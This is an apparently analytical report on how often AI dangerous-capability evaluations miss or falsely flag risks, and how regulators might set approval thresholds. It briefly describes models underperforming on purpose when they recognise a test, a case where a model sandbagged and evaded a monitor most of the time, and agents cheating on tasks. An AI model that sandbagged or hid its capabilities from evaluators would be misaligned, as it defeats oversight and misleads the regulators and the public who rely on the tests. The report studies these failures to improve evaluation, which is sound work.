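All of these alternatives lower the estimate but keep it just inside the published interval. Others raise it. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the analysis accounts for people's failed attempts as well as their successes. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and extra runs of the model would not reveal the error.

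The same reanalysis found that the speed of progress is much more robust, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every variation. This is awkward for regulators because a cut-off applies to the length of the horizon, not how fast it grows.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that saw a model make the first gain could badly misjudge how close it was to making the second.

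### Weak elicitation

METR has directly measured how much the testing software affects results. In January 2026, it reported results for five models on the same tasks with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the older scaffold. Switching to the newer one lowered GPT-4o's estimated time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78. Both differences nearly disappeared on METR's enlarged task suite.

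Results from METR's two scaffolds differed by a third at most, while Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on memory flaws from 5% to 71%. This is probably because METR compared two good scaffolds, while Naptime compared a good one with a basic one. A regulator reading a clean result usually can't tell whether a better scaffold would change it a little or a lot.

Weak elicitation lowers scores and so produces misses. Better preparation helps with this, but running more trials with the same set-up does not. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes any spurious failures, and then runs the model on a separate, larger set. It also checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks, which is often longer than outside evaluators get.

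Published research has a similar weakness. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. That gap is about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, the gap was 3.52 points, so some of the larger figure may come from guessing at dates. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was available, 21.2% reported whether the reasoning mode was on.

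These were not tests for dangerous capabilities, and a gap between models does not show that any paper's finding was wrong. The audit illustrates how small shortfalls can compound. If a test gets 95% of the available performance from each of nine settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, and the losses multiply, it gets 63% overall. In practice the settings interact, so a good choice on one can make up for a poor choice on another.

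How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at this, but perhaps not a state. The same test can therefore have a low miss rate for one threat and a high one for another.

### Errors by the grader

An automatic grader can pass bad work or fail good work. After publishing results from its task suite for ten months, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 others, nearly a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an easy way to cheat, or a mistake in the scoring code.

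This does not mean that a third of the scores were wrong, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. But GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, partly because METR had also added 73 tasks.

Cheating raises scores. To find it, METR searches its records with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Faulty scoring code can raise or lower a score, and counting refusals as failures lowers it, as in OpenAI's laboratory know-how test. Reading a sample of the transcripts helps with all of these errors, but adding more runs doesn't, because the same scoring mistake occurs every time.

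Even an automatic grader that works as intended may measure too little, since code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to any colleague. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when a program checks it.

### Tasks that stand in for real work

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

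METR's November update provides similar evidence. It included tasks that require judgment, and in one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In both cases, tests with checkable answers made the models look more capable than they were at the real work. In a dangerous-capability test, this would produce false alarms. A stand-in test can also miss a real danger if an attacker finds a way to cause the harm that doesn't require what the test measures. Adding more questions of the same type only makes the score on the wrong task more precise. To find out how good the stand-in is, researchers have to compare it with something closer to the harm, such as an uplift trial in biology.

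### Small groups in uplift trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

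The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

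The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, roughly a tripling of the odds, and had recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

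These real miss rates, 27% for a tripling and 64% for a doubling, can go straight into Bayes' rule. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of success and an 80% chance that it makes no difference, and the trial has the conventional 5% false-alarm rate. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or 0.67, and lowers the regulator's 20% only to 14%. If the regulator instead sees a 20% chance of a tripling, the same result lowers it to 6.6%. More participants would help, but detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take a little over 300 people in each group.

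When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, they found that the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, they also fitted a model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. It would therefore be a misreading to take the trial's main result, which was no significant difference, as showing no uplift.

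The trial could have produced a false alarm too. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture, by 79.7% to 62.5%. Among everyone the researchers had randomised, the difference just missed significance. The researchers compared the groups on four separate tasks, and four independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. (There is other evidence that the cell culture benefit was real, since the AI group also got there about six days sooner.)

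Adding participants would not remove some of the trial's errors, and most of these make uplift look smaller. The researchers counted 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which dilutes any difference between the groups. Four people in the internet group admitted to some AI use, although leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because users will get more skilled and the models have improved since.

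The trial is also a check on the benchmarks. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology tests, including one made up of virology questions. But the models' strong scores came with little or no improvement in finished laboratory work, which counts against the premise of OpenAI's virology test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. So when such a benchmark flagged a mid-2025 model, the flag may well have been a false alarm about novices. It is not yet known whether that still holds for a model as strong as Astra.

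Small groups are still a problem when the tasks are done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people without a science background answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a science background attempt coding tasks, typically one each. Ten people can produce many answers, but answers from the same person resemble one another, as prompts from the same template do.

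Another approach is to give everyone the same task, so that differences between tasks can't obscure the effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared a new model with an older one, whereas the biology trial compared using AI with not using it. An uplift figure means little to a regulator who doesn't know what the comparison group used, and the same model will show less uplift as the tools available to everyone improve.

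### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test and holds back will look safer than it is. So far testers have relied more on judgment than on measurement to deal with this problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't include a miss rate.

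### Which error rates anyone knows

Testers can calculate the part of the miss rate that comes from chance. Suppose a regulator flags every model whose estimated time horizon is above a cut-off, and one model's true horizon is twice that cut-off. The model will get a clean result about 3% of the time if its estimate is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5, and about 14% of the time if it is as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is only roughly true for Opus 4.6. A model whose true horizon is half the cut-off would be wrongly flagged about as often. A model whose true horizon is just above the cut-off will get a clean result about half the time, however many tasks the test has.

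A test's miss rate therefore depends on how far past the cut-off a model is, and a regulator that hears "20%" should ask which dangerous models that figure refers to.

Researchers have measured few miss rates directly. In one such measurement, the OpenAI monitor missed at least 89% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged and hidden it. Astra was following instructions, and a model acting on its own might be easier or harder to catch.

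Nobody knows how often weak elicitation causes a miss. The Naptime result covers a single model, and estimating a miss rate would take many models with known capabilities. Nobody knows how often benchmarks in biology or cybersecurity raise false alarms about real harm either, because researchers can't let people attempt real attacks and count how many succeed. The 20% and 10% in the running example are plausible compared with the rates that chance alone produces, but no measurement shows that they are typical once these other errors are included.

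## When a regulator should approve, refuse or ask for more tests

In the running example, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 5.3%. Whether that is low enough for release depends on how bad releasing a dangerous model would be compared with holding back a safe one.

### The approval threshold

Set the cost of holding back a safe model at 1, and suppose that releasing a dangerous one costs L times as much. If the probability of danger is p, approval has an expected cost of p × L and refusal has an expected cost of 1 − p. Approval is the better choice when p × L is no more than 1 − p, which rearranges to

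p ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of danger at which the regulator would still approve release. Equivalently, the regulator should approve when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L.

| L | Approval threshold | Decision after a clean result (5.3%) | Highest miss rate at which a clean result wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Approve | 40% |
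| 19 | 5% | Refuse | 18.9% |
| 99 | 1% | Refuse | 3.6% |

The last column keeps the 20% prior and the 10% false-alarm rate and varies only the miss rate, which nobody fully knows for a real test. At L = 9, the regulator would be right to approve even if the test missed twice as many dangerous models as assumed. At L = 99, approval would be right only if the test caught more than 96% of dangerous models.

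Choosing L requires estimating the damage and deciding how to weigh deaths against lost benefits, so reasonable people will choose different values. The right value also depends on the alternatives. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, refusing this one prevents less harm, so L is lower. A developer that bears only a small part of the damage will also act as though L were low. At L = 1, it would release a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous.

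### What a test is worth

Suppose L is 9. Without a test, the regulator's expected loss is 1.80 if it approves a model (a 20% chance of a loss of 9) and 0.80 if it refuses (an 80% chance of a loss of 1), so it refuses. With the test, it can approve models that get a clean result and refuse those that get a flag. Dangerous models with clean results are 4% of all models and cause a loss of 9 each, which adds 0.36 to the expected loss. Safe models with flags are 8% of all models and cause a loss of 1 each, which adds 0.08. The expected loss falls from 0.80 to 0.44, so the test is worth 0.36.

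At L = 19, the same test is worth nothing. The regulator would refuse without a test and would still refuse after a clean result, because 5.3% is above its 5% threshold. If it approved on a clean result, its expected loss would be 0.84, which is higher than if it ignored the test and refused.

The test is most valuable at L = 4, where a regulator without it could not choose between approval and refusal. No result would lead the regulator to approve if L is above 18, or to refuse if L is below 0.5.

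Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Many doctors would skip this test because they would treat the patient either way.

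For a regulator with L = 9, the test in the running example can change the decision if the prior is between 1.4% and 33%. At L = 19, the range is 0.7% to 19.1%, so a prior of 20% is just outside it. Both ranges are narrower if the test costs money or takes time.

At L = 19, halving the test's miss rate to 10% would cut the regulator's expected loss from 0.80 to 0.46. Moving the cut-off on the existing test may help just as much. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests produce a score, and that the best cut-off depends on the prior. Analysts who treat the cut-off as fixed will underestimate the value of such a test.

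The best cut-off also depends on L. Suppose the scores of dangerous and safe models follow bell curves of equal width. A stricter cut-off that raised the share of dangerous models caught from 80% to 95% would also raise the share of safe models flagged from 10% to about 32%. A model with a clean result would then have a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and the expected loss at L = 19 would fall to 0.44. The developer may have chosen its cut-off for a lower L, so a regulator needs to see the score itself.

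### Turning costs into sample sizes

For tests that count harmful responses, Kaur converts L into a number of prompts. A test with no harmful responses must bring the odds of danger down to 1 to L, so it has to multiply them by at most

τ = 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

The number of prompts this takes is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p × (1 − r)]

Here p is the dangerous model's harm rate per prompt, and r is the safe model's harm rate as a fraction of p. Kaur's own example has L = 100 and even prior odds, so the odds must fall by a factor of 100. The table below uses the exact formula and the running example's 20% prior, and again assumes that a safe model does harm half as often as a dangerous one.

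| L | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 161 | 1,621 | 16,218 |
| 19 | 310 | 3,114 | 31,161 |
| 99 | 637 | 6,413 | 64,172 |

Raising L from 9 to 99 only quadruples the number of prompts needed, because that number depends on the logarithm of L, while a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. Two officials who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore want tests of fairly similar size, but a disagreement about how often a dangerous model would do harm can make the required test impractically large. The 520 prompts of AdvBench are enough for L = 19 at a harm rate of 1%, but too few for any row of the table at 0.1%.

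Multiplying the prior odds by some factor has the same effect as multiplying L by it. A regulator that starts at 50% instead of 20% has four times the prior odds, so it needs as much evidence as if L were four times as large. These figures also assume independent prompts. With the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier example, the test would need about 10,600 prompts instead of 3,114.

### How drug regulators set error rates

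Drug regulators must also weigh approving a bad product against rejecting a good one. By convention, a drug trial has a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug and enrolls enough patients to have about an 80% chance of passing an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call these numbers somewhat arbitrary and note that they came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less damage.

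*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the cost of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and the cost of rejecting an effective one. It then calculates the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected cost. For pancreatic cancer drugs, it found that the best false-approval rate is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard, because patients who are dying and have no other treatment lose much more when an effective drug is rejected than when an ineffective one is approved. For prostate cancer, it found a best rate of 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard. The 2015 version of the paper put the best rate at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

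Approving an ineffective drug is like clearing a dangerous model, so the rate at which ineffective drugs are approved is comparable to a safety evaluation's miss rate. A 20% rate would be reasonable for a pancreatic cancer drug but far too high for a prostate cancer drug. Trials should also be larger when the decision will affect more people, which applies fairly strongly to AI models with hundreds of millions of users.

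The calculation also works backwards. Montazerhodjat and Lo show how to infer from an existing standard the costs that the regulator implicitly assumes. In the running example, a regulator that approves after a clean result is acting as though L is at most 18.

AI regulators can't copy the method directly, because health agencies have detailed statistics on deaths and disability from each disease and nothing similar exists for AI catastrophes. Even drug regulators have been slow to set error rates according to the harm each kind of error does. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has drafted guidance on trials that use Bayesian methods to judge whether a drug works. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticizes the draft because the first way it gives of designing such a trial is to calibrate it to a false-approval rate.

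### Testing further before deciding

A regulator close to its threshold can ask for more evidence. Suppose L is 19 and the model has had one clean result. Refusing now has an expected loss of 0.95. If the regulator waits for a second, independent test and approves only if that is clean too, the expected loss falls to 0.29, not counting the delay. If refusing a safe model would delay it by a year, the second test is worth waiting for as long as it takes less than about eight months.

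The case for waiting is weaker if half of the misses recur on every run, as they might with poor elicitation. The expected loss then falls only to 0.65, and the second run is worth a wait of about four months. Under the same assumption, repeating the test is pointless at L = 99 because it can never reduce the risk below 2.4%, so the regulator would need a different test.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) builds on the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work to give a general account of when to stop testing. Evidence arrives continuously and costs money to collect. Before release, the best policy has two cut-offs for the probability of danger. The regulator approves once the probability falls to the lower cut-off, refuses once it rises to the higher one, and keeps testing in between. Evidence keeps arriving after release, and another cut-off determines when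 to withdraw the product.

In Henry and colleagues' model, the developer pays for the tests and can stop at any time. If society gains much more from a good product than the developer does, the developer tends to stop testing too early. They conclude that the regulator should then lower its standards for both approval and withdrawal, to give the developer more reason to test. This conclusion is uncomfortable for AI because the models with the largest public benefits may also be the ones that most need testing.

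### Releasing to a few people first

Some evidence about a model's safety emerges only when people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the model to a test group of a certain size. After seeing the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

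Immediate release is right if the expected benefit to each user exceeds the expected harm that the user's access does to everyone. An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself. In a population of N households, it will therefore tolerate N + 1 times as much outside harm as it should. When the model is too risky for immediate release, the best size for the test group is

test group = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

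up to a maximum of κ, the size at which the test is certain to yield information. For a smaller group, the chance of learning something is the group's size as a fraction of κ, raised to the power α. Λ is the expected benefit of learning divided by the immediate harm from one more user. If α is one half, doubling Λ makes the best test group four times as large.

Taxes, which economists usually recommend for harmful activities, fail in this model because developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't tell by how much. If the regulator taxes the damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too widely. Limited liability makes this worse, since the developer can ignore any damage beyond what it could pay for. A tax set in advance would have to correct for the developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their bills by pretending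 to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because every developer, whatever it privately believes, wants at least as many users as the regulator would allow, and so goes up to the limit.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can reverse an early release, after which the model does no further harm. That is plausible for a model that runs only on the developer's computers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that contain what it learned in training, nobody can recall the copies. Switching off a model also wouldn't stop harm already under way, such as a pandemic it had helped to start.

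In the running example, the value of a limited release depends heavily on whether the regulator can withdraw a dangerous model, and at what loss. Suppose nobody has tested the model yet and L is 9, so that releasing a safe model has a benefit of 1 and releasing a dangerous one does a harm of 9. Full release is then worth −1.0 on average, refusal is worth 0, and relying on the pass/fail test is worth 0.36. Now suppose that a limited release carries a tenth of the benefit and harm and always reveals whether the model is dangerous. If the regulator can withdraw a dangerous model without loss, the limited release is worth 0.62, more than the test. If withdrawal causes a loss of more than 3.1, refusal is better than the limited release. If withdrawal is impossible, the limited release only delays full release, so it is also worth −1.0.

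*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If a regulator will learn an activity's true effect only after the activity starts, it should block the activity in advance only if the expected effect is harmful and undoing it later would be expensive enough. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that companies may raise that cost on purpose. Their example is Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp into its own platform after regulators had approved the purchase, making a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could do something similar by getting hospitals and government offices to depend on a model during its trial period.

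Limiting a release to a small group reduces harm only if harm grows with the number of users. One malicious user could be enough for a biological attack. The developer can reduce that danger by admitting only people it trusts, but then it will learn little about what malicious users would do. A limited release is better for finding accidents and everyday misuse.

In cybersecurity, early access can reduce the danger as well as reveal it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers, who look for software flaws to exploit, and defenders, who must find the same flaws, write and test a fix, and wait for users to install it. A stronger AI model helps the defenders if they get it first, but not if both sides get it at the same time or it is withheld from both. The best head start balances this benefit against the drawbacks of delaying general release.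 Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. The result depends on keeping the AI model from attackers during the head start, and the paper's estimates of what each side can do come from a panel of language models.

### When capabilities outrun the tests

A regulator that approves one model after another also has to worry about its tests going out of date. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this with a scale of danger from 0 to 10. AI systems move up the scale by one point per time step, and the regulator wants to know when they pass 5. The tests have a detection rate r at each level. If r is constant, the chance that a system d points past the threshold has escaped detection is

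e^(−r × d)

A system one point past the threshold has a 14% chance of going undetected when the detection rate is 2, and a 61% chance when the rate is 0.5. In the simulations, the better tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate detect it 1.5 steps late and have just under a 10% chance of missing it entirely.

Those figures assume equally good tests at every level. If there are fewer tests above level 6, the weaker set has a 40% chance of missing the crossing, compared with about 10% for the stronger set. If the danger threshold lies in the range with few tests, each set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but METR has had a similar problem, with too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models.

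Competition can widen the gap. Bova and colleagues simulate developers that spend generously on tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for fast release grow. The tests stay accurate for a while and then fail just past the danger threshold, after regulators have learned to trust them. A miss rate measured on last year's models may therefore be much too low for this year's. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more serious dangers that no model has yet shown. This work should start early, because a late start means building more tests in less time, with less information about where to aim them.

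### How large a safety margin should be

One way to allow for all these errors is to set the cut-off below the level of capability that would be dangerous. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that covers weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the test, and safeguards that users get around. An Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) allowed release without extra safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the company's thresholds, but neither wording gives a number for the margin.

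For random error, the number is easy to work out. Suppose a regulator wants to flag 95% of the models whose true time horizon is exactly at the dangerous level. If its estimates are as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it has to put the cut-off at about 54% of that level. If they are as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, the cut-off has to be at about 35%. (Both figures again treat the errors as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

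Such margins hold back many safe models. For a model with half the dangerous time horizon, adding a margin raises the chance of a flag from 3% to 41% with the smaller uncertainty, and from 14% to 71% with the larger. Some of those models would have sped up medical research or helped defenders fix software, and a regulator that ignores these losses is setting L too high. The pancreatic cancer result shows that caution about approval can also lead to deaths.

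A margin should also cover only the errors that the regulator has not already counted. If it has raised its estimate of the miss rate to allow for poor elicitation, it should not lower the approval threshold for the same reason. If the miss rate is equally likely to be 20% or 50%, the regulator can use the average, 35%, which gives a risk of 8.9% after a clean result. That is low enough for approval at L = 9, but a regulator that assumed a 50% miss rate would calculate a risk of 12.2% and refuse.

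Better measurement lets a regulator hold up fewer safe models without being less cautious. If the uncertainty narrowed from that of the Opus 4.6 estimate to that of the Opus 4.5 estimate, the regulator could raise its cut-off by about half without missing more of the models at the dangerous level. A developer that wants faster approval therefore has a reason to pay for harder and more varied tasks.

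## What a developer can prove with an imperfect test

A developer that wants approval usually chooses the test, the cut-off and the form of the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much someone in this position can gain. In their model, a sender who does not yet know the truth chooses how to investigate it and commits to reporting the result. A receiver sees the design and the result, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and makes a decision. Choosing the design gives the sender an advantage even with honest reporting and a receiver who makes no mistakes.

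Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit them all without an investigation and convict only the 30 guilty ones after a perfect one. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

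Bayes' rule allows this because it fixes only the average of the judge's beliefs. Her belief in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. A perfect investigation would make her certain of guilt in 30 cases, but that is more certainty than the prosecutor needs. Pooling some innocent defendants with the guilty ones lowers her belief to the minimum at which she will still convict.

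Pooling helps the sender because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 50%. In *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) study receivers who try to estimate the truth. They prove that if the sender's expected payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief, the sender does best by revealing either everything or nothing.

### The limits in the running example

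A developer wants approval as a prosecutor wants a conviction. Suppose the regulator approves a model if its chance of being dangerous is at most 10%, and that out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. With a perfect test, the developer could commit to a reporting rule that passes all the safe models and about 89 of the dangerous ones. A model that passed would then have a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would approve 88.9% of models.

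The noisy test gives 760 models a clean result, and 40 of these (5.3%) are dangerous. The developer can therefore also pass about 64 of the 240 flagged models, chosen at random, before the share of dangerous models among all those passed reaches 10%.

| Share of models approved | Threshold 10% | Threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, reported as it stands | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect test, best reporting rule | 88.9% | 84.2% |
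| Noisy test, reported as it stands | 76% | 0% |
| Noisy test, best reporting rule | 82.4% | 0% |

No reporting rule lets the noisy test meet the 5% threshold, because a pass that mixes clean results with flags leaves a risk of between 5.3% and 66.7%.

The fixed average also gives a formula for the limit:

highest approval rate = (w − prior) ÷ (w − threshold)

Here w is the probability of danger after the worst possible result, which is 100% for the perfect test and 66.7% for the noisy one. The formula holds when the prior is above the threshold and the probability of danger after the best possible result is at or below it. As the regulator lowers its threshold from 10% to 5.3%, the noisy test's limit falls gradually from 82.4% to 76%. At any threshold below 5.3%, the limit is zero.

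Lowering either error rate can make persuasion possible. At the 5% threshold, halving the miss rate to 10% raises the limit from zero to 76.6%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% raises it to 80%, but a clean result then carries a risk of exactly 5%, so it only just meets the threshold. At thresholds below 4.8%, the developer has to lower the miss rate, because a clean result would carry a 4.8% risk even if the test never gave a false alarm. Once persuasion is possible, halving the false-alarm rate helps more. At the 10% threshold, it raises the limit from 82.4% to 85.7%, while halving the miss rate raises it only to 83.1%.

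A developer whose test produces a score can pass the flagged models with the mildest scores, which wins approval for more models than passing flagged ones at random. If the scores of safe and dangerous models again follow bell curves of equal width, a developer facing the 10% threshold would loosen its cut-off until the test missed 43% of dangerous models, and would win approval for 86.6% of all models. At the 5% threshold, a cut-off slightly stricter than the original would win approval for 75% of models, while a pass/fail result would win approval for none. Reporting only a pass or a fail can therefore leave out evidence that would have persuaded a strict regulator.

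A lenient regulator may get no evidence. If the threshold is 20% or higher, the regulator in the example would approve every model without a test, so the developer does best by not running one. Yet the test would be most useful to the regulator when the threshold is 20%.

### Why noise removes options

Under David Blackwell's ordering, one test is at least as informative as another if randomly relabelling its results can reproduce the other's. Relabelling 20% of the dangerous models as clean and 10% of the safe ones as flagged turns perfect results into those of the noisy test. The reverse is impossible because relabelling noisy results cannot make them certain. A developer with a perfect test can therefore use any reporting rule that a noisy test allows, so noise can never raise the developer's limit.

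*A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (Hossain, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to a social media platform that tries to persuade users not to share false posts. The platform has to rely on classifiers that sometimes misjudge posts. In one example with 90% accurate classifiers, its best signals cut the share of misinformation among shared posts from 30% to 17%. Hossain and colleagues also prove that, when classifiers have symmetric errors, one is at least as good as another for every problem of this kind only if it can support every signalling rule the other can.

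Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. A test with a 10% miss rate and a 30% false-alarm rate has more convincing clean results than the running example's test, but less convincing flags. At the 10% threshold, it gives the developer a limit of 69.6%, compared with 82.4% for the original test. At the 5% threshold, its limit is 60.4%, compared with zero for the original. Which test a developer would choose depends on how strict the regulator is. The standard theory usually assumes that the sender can run any test, as *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) points out, but a developer can only choose among the tests that exist.

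Extra noise can help the developer if it enters after the report, such as when officials misread it. Suppose the developer has a perfect test, but officials misread a fifth of all reports as their opposite. At the 10% threshold, the developer's limit is then 71.1%. If officials also mistook 22% of the reports they would otherwise read as flags for clean results, the limit would rise to 75%, because some safe models they would have wrongly read as flagged would now be approved.

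*Noisy persuasion* (Tsakas and Tsakas, 2021) explains that more of this kind of noise can help a sender by changing the pattern of errors. An earlier version (Tsakas and Tsakas, 2018) found that this happens often, but not when the two sources of noise have a similar basic structure. In the prosecutor's case with symmetric noise, the sender also gains from having more possible messages. A developer whose reports are easy to misread may therefore prefer complicated ones.

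### Who gains from a better test

A 10% threshold corresponds to L = 9, where reporting the noisy test's results as they stand cuts the regulator's expected loss from 0.80 to 0.44. If the developer chooses the reporting rule, the loss returns to 0.80, because the extra dangerous models approved cancel the whole benefit of testing. The loss is still 0.80 even if the test is perfect, and only the developer gains from the better test, as its approval rate rises from 82.4% to 88.9%.

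So the regulator should ask for the unprocessed results. A perfect test would then cut the regulator's loss from 0.44 to zero. But a developer that has to report unprocessed results may want a worse test. Halving the miss rate from 20% to 10% would lower its approval rate from 76% to 74%, since the test would catch more of its dangerous models. Weakening the elicitation until the miss rate reached 40% would raise the approval rate to 80%, and a clean result would still just meet the 10% threshold. At a 5% threshold, the developer would want to cut the miss rate only from 20% to 18.9%. Both the developer and the regulator would gain from fewer false alarms.

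Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, model a sender that privately knows how accurate a test it can run. Their tests are equally accurate on good and bad cases, and the receiver cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Below a certain accuracy, even the best result fails to win approval. Extending their calculation to other values of L gives

minimum accuracy = (L × prior odds) ÷ (1 + L × prior odds)

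With the running example's prior odds of 0.25, a test must be at least 69% accurate when L = 9, 83% when L = 19 and 96% when L = 99.

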